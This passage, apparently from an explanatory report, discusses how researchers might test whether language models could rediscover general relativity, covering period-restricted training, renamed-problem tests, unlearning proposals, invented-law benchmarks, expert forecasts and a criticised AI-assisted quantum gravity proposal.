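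Poor scans of old books are one reason these models are weak. In the talkie project's tests, models trained on standard machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. If one of these models fails to find general relativity, that is weak evidence of what a larger model could do with the same knowledge.

Michael Hla attempted a version of the test with GPT-1900 in March 2026. He trained the model further on physics texts from before 1900, then rewarded it for making discoveries. Shalyt and colleagues cite his attempt but say that no AI has discovered a new principle.

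Researchers could instead give a powerful modern model a disguised version of the problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tried this with an open model of 20 billion parameters. The model had to pick which of two explanations reinterprets a known result, such as Einstein's or Lorentz's account of moving bodies. It was right 87% of the time with the real names, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when the researchers had renamed everything.

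The exception was special relativity, where the model chose Einstein's account every time, even after the renaming, because it could recognise 1/√(1 − v²) from its algebra alone. A test of general relativity would have the same problem with any formula that physicists write in a standard form.

*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes making a model forget a result and everything that would reveal it, then asking the model to derive the result again. Yang has not yet tried this. For general relativity, the model would have to forget black holes, gravitational waves, the expansion of the universe and the relativistic corrections in satellite navigation, among other things. It would be hard to tell whether the model had forgotten enough, or whether it had lost some of the physics it needed for the derivation.

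Invented laws avoid this problem, since no text describes them. The benchmark of Ji and colleagues uses such laws, but the models it tested only had to combine functions from a small vocabulary, not invent a concept comparable to curved spacetime.

### What researchers expect

Adam Brown, who like Zahavy works at Google DeepMind, is more optimistic. He told Patel, in *Adam Brown*, that inventing general relativity from the physics of 1900 may be the last thing language models learn to do, but that it might happen "perhaps in 10 years". He grants that the models appear to interpolate, filling in gaps between things they have already seen. But he says they interpolate between increasingly abstract ideas, and suggests that at a high enough level of abstraction, the step from Newton to Einstein is interpolation too.

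That is hard to test, because almost any discovery looks like interpolation once someone knows both the starting point and the result. Brown said in the interview that models at the time mostly handled undergraduate-level material, although the best had just begun to get nearly everything right on his graduate exam in general relativity. The research problems that Astra solved in 2026 are well beyond that level. This is rapid progress in deduction, but it is weaker evidence about when a model might propose a new principle.

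John Sous, a physicist at Yale, makes a similar distinction in The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* He expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult. But he says interesting physics begins with something confusing, and that it is "not clear yet" whether AI can carry out a whole research project.

Theorists looking for a quantum theory of gravity have even less to guide them than Einstein had. He could test his theory against Mercury's orbit, but no measurement yet favours one theory of quantum gravity over another. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published a proposal that he had developed with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the theory leads back to Einstein's equations at low energies and gives the accepted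 formula for the entropy of a black hole. Both are checks against existing theory. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that he attributed to the AI, and Peter Woit called the work a "publicity stunt".
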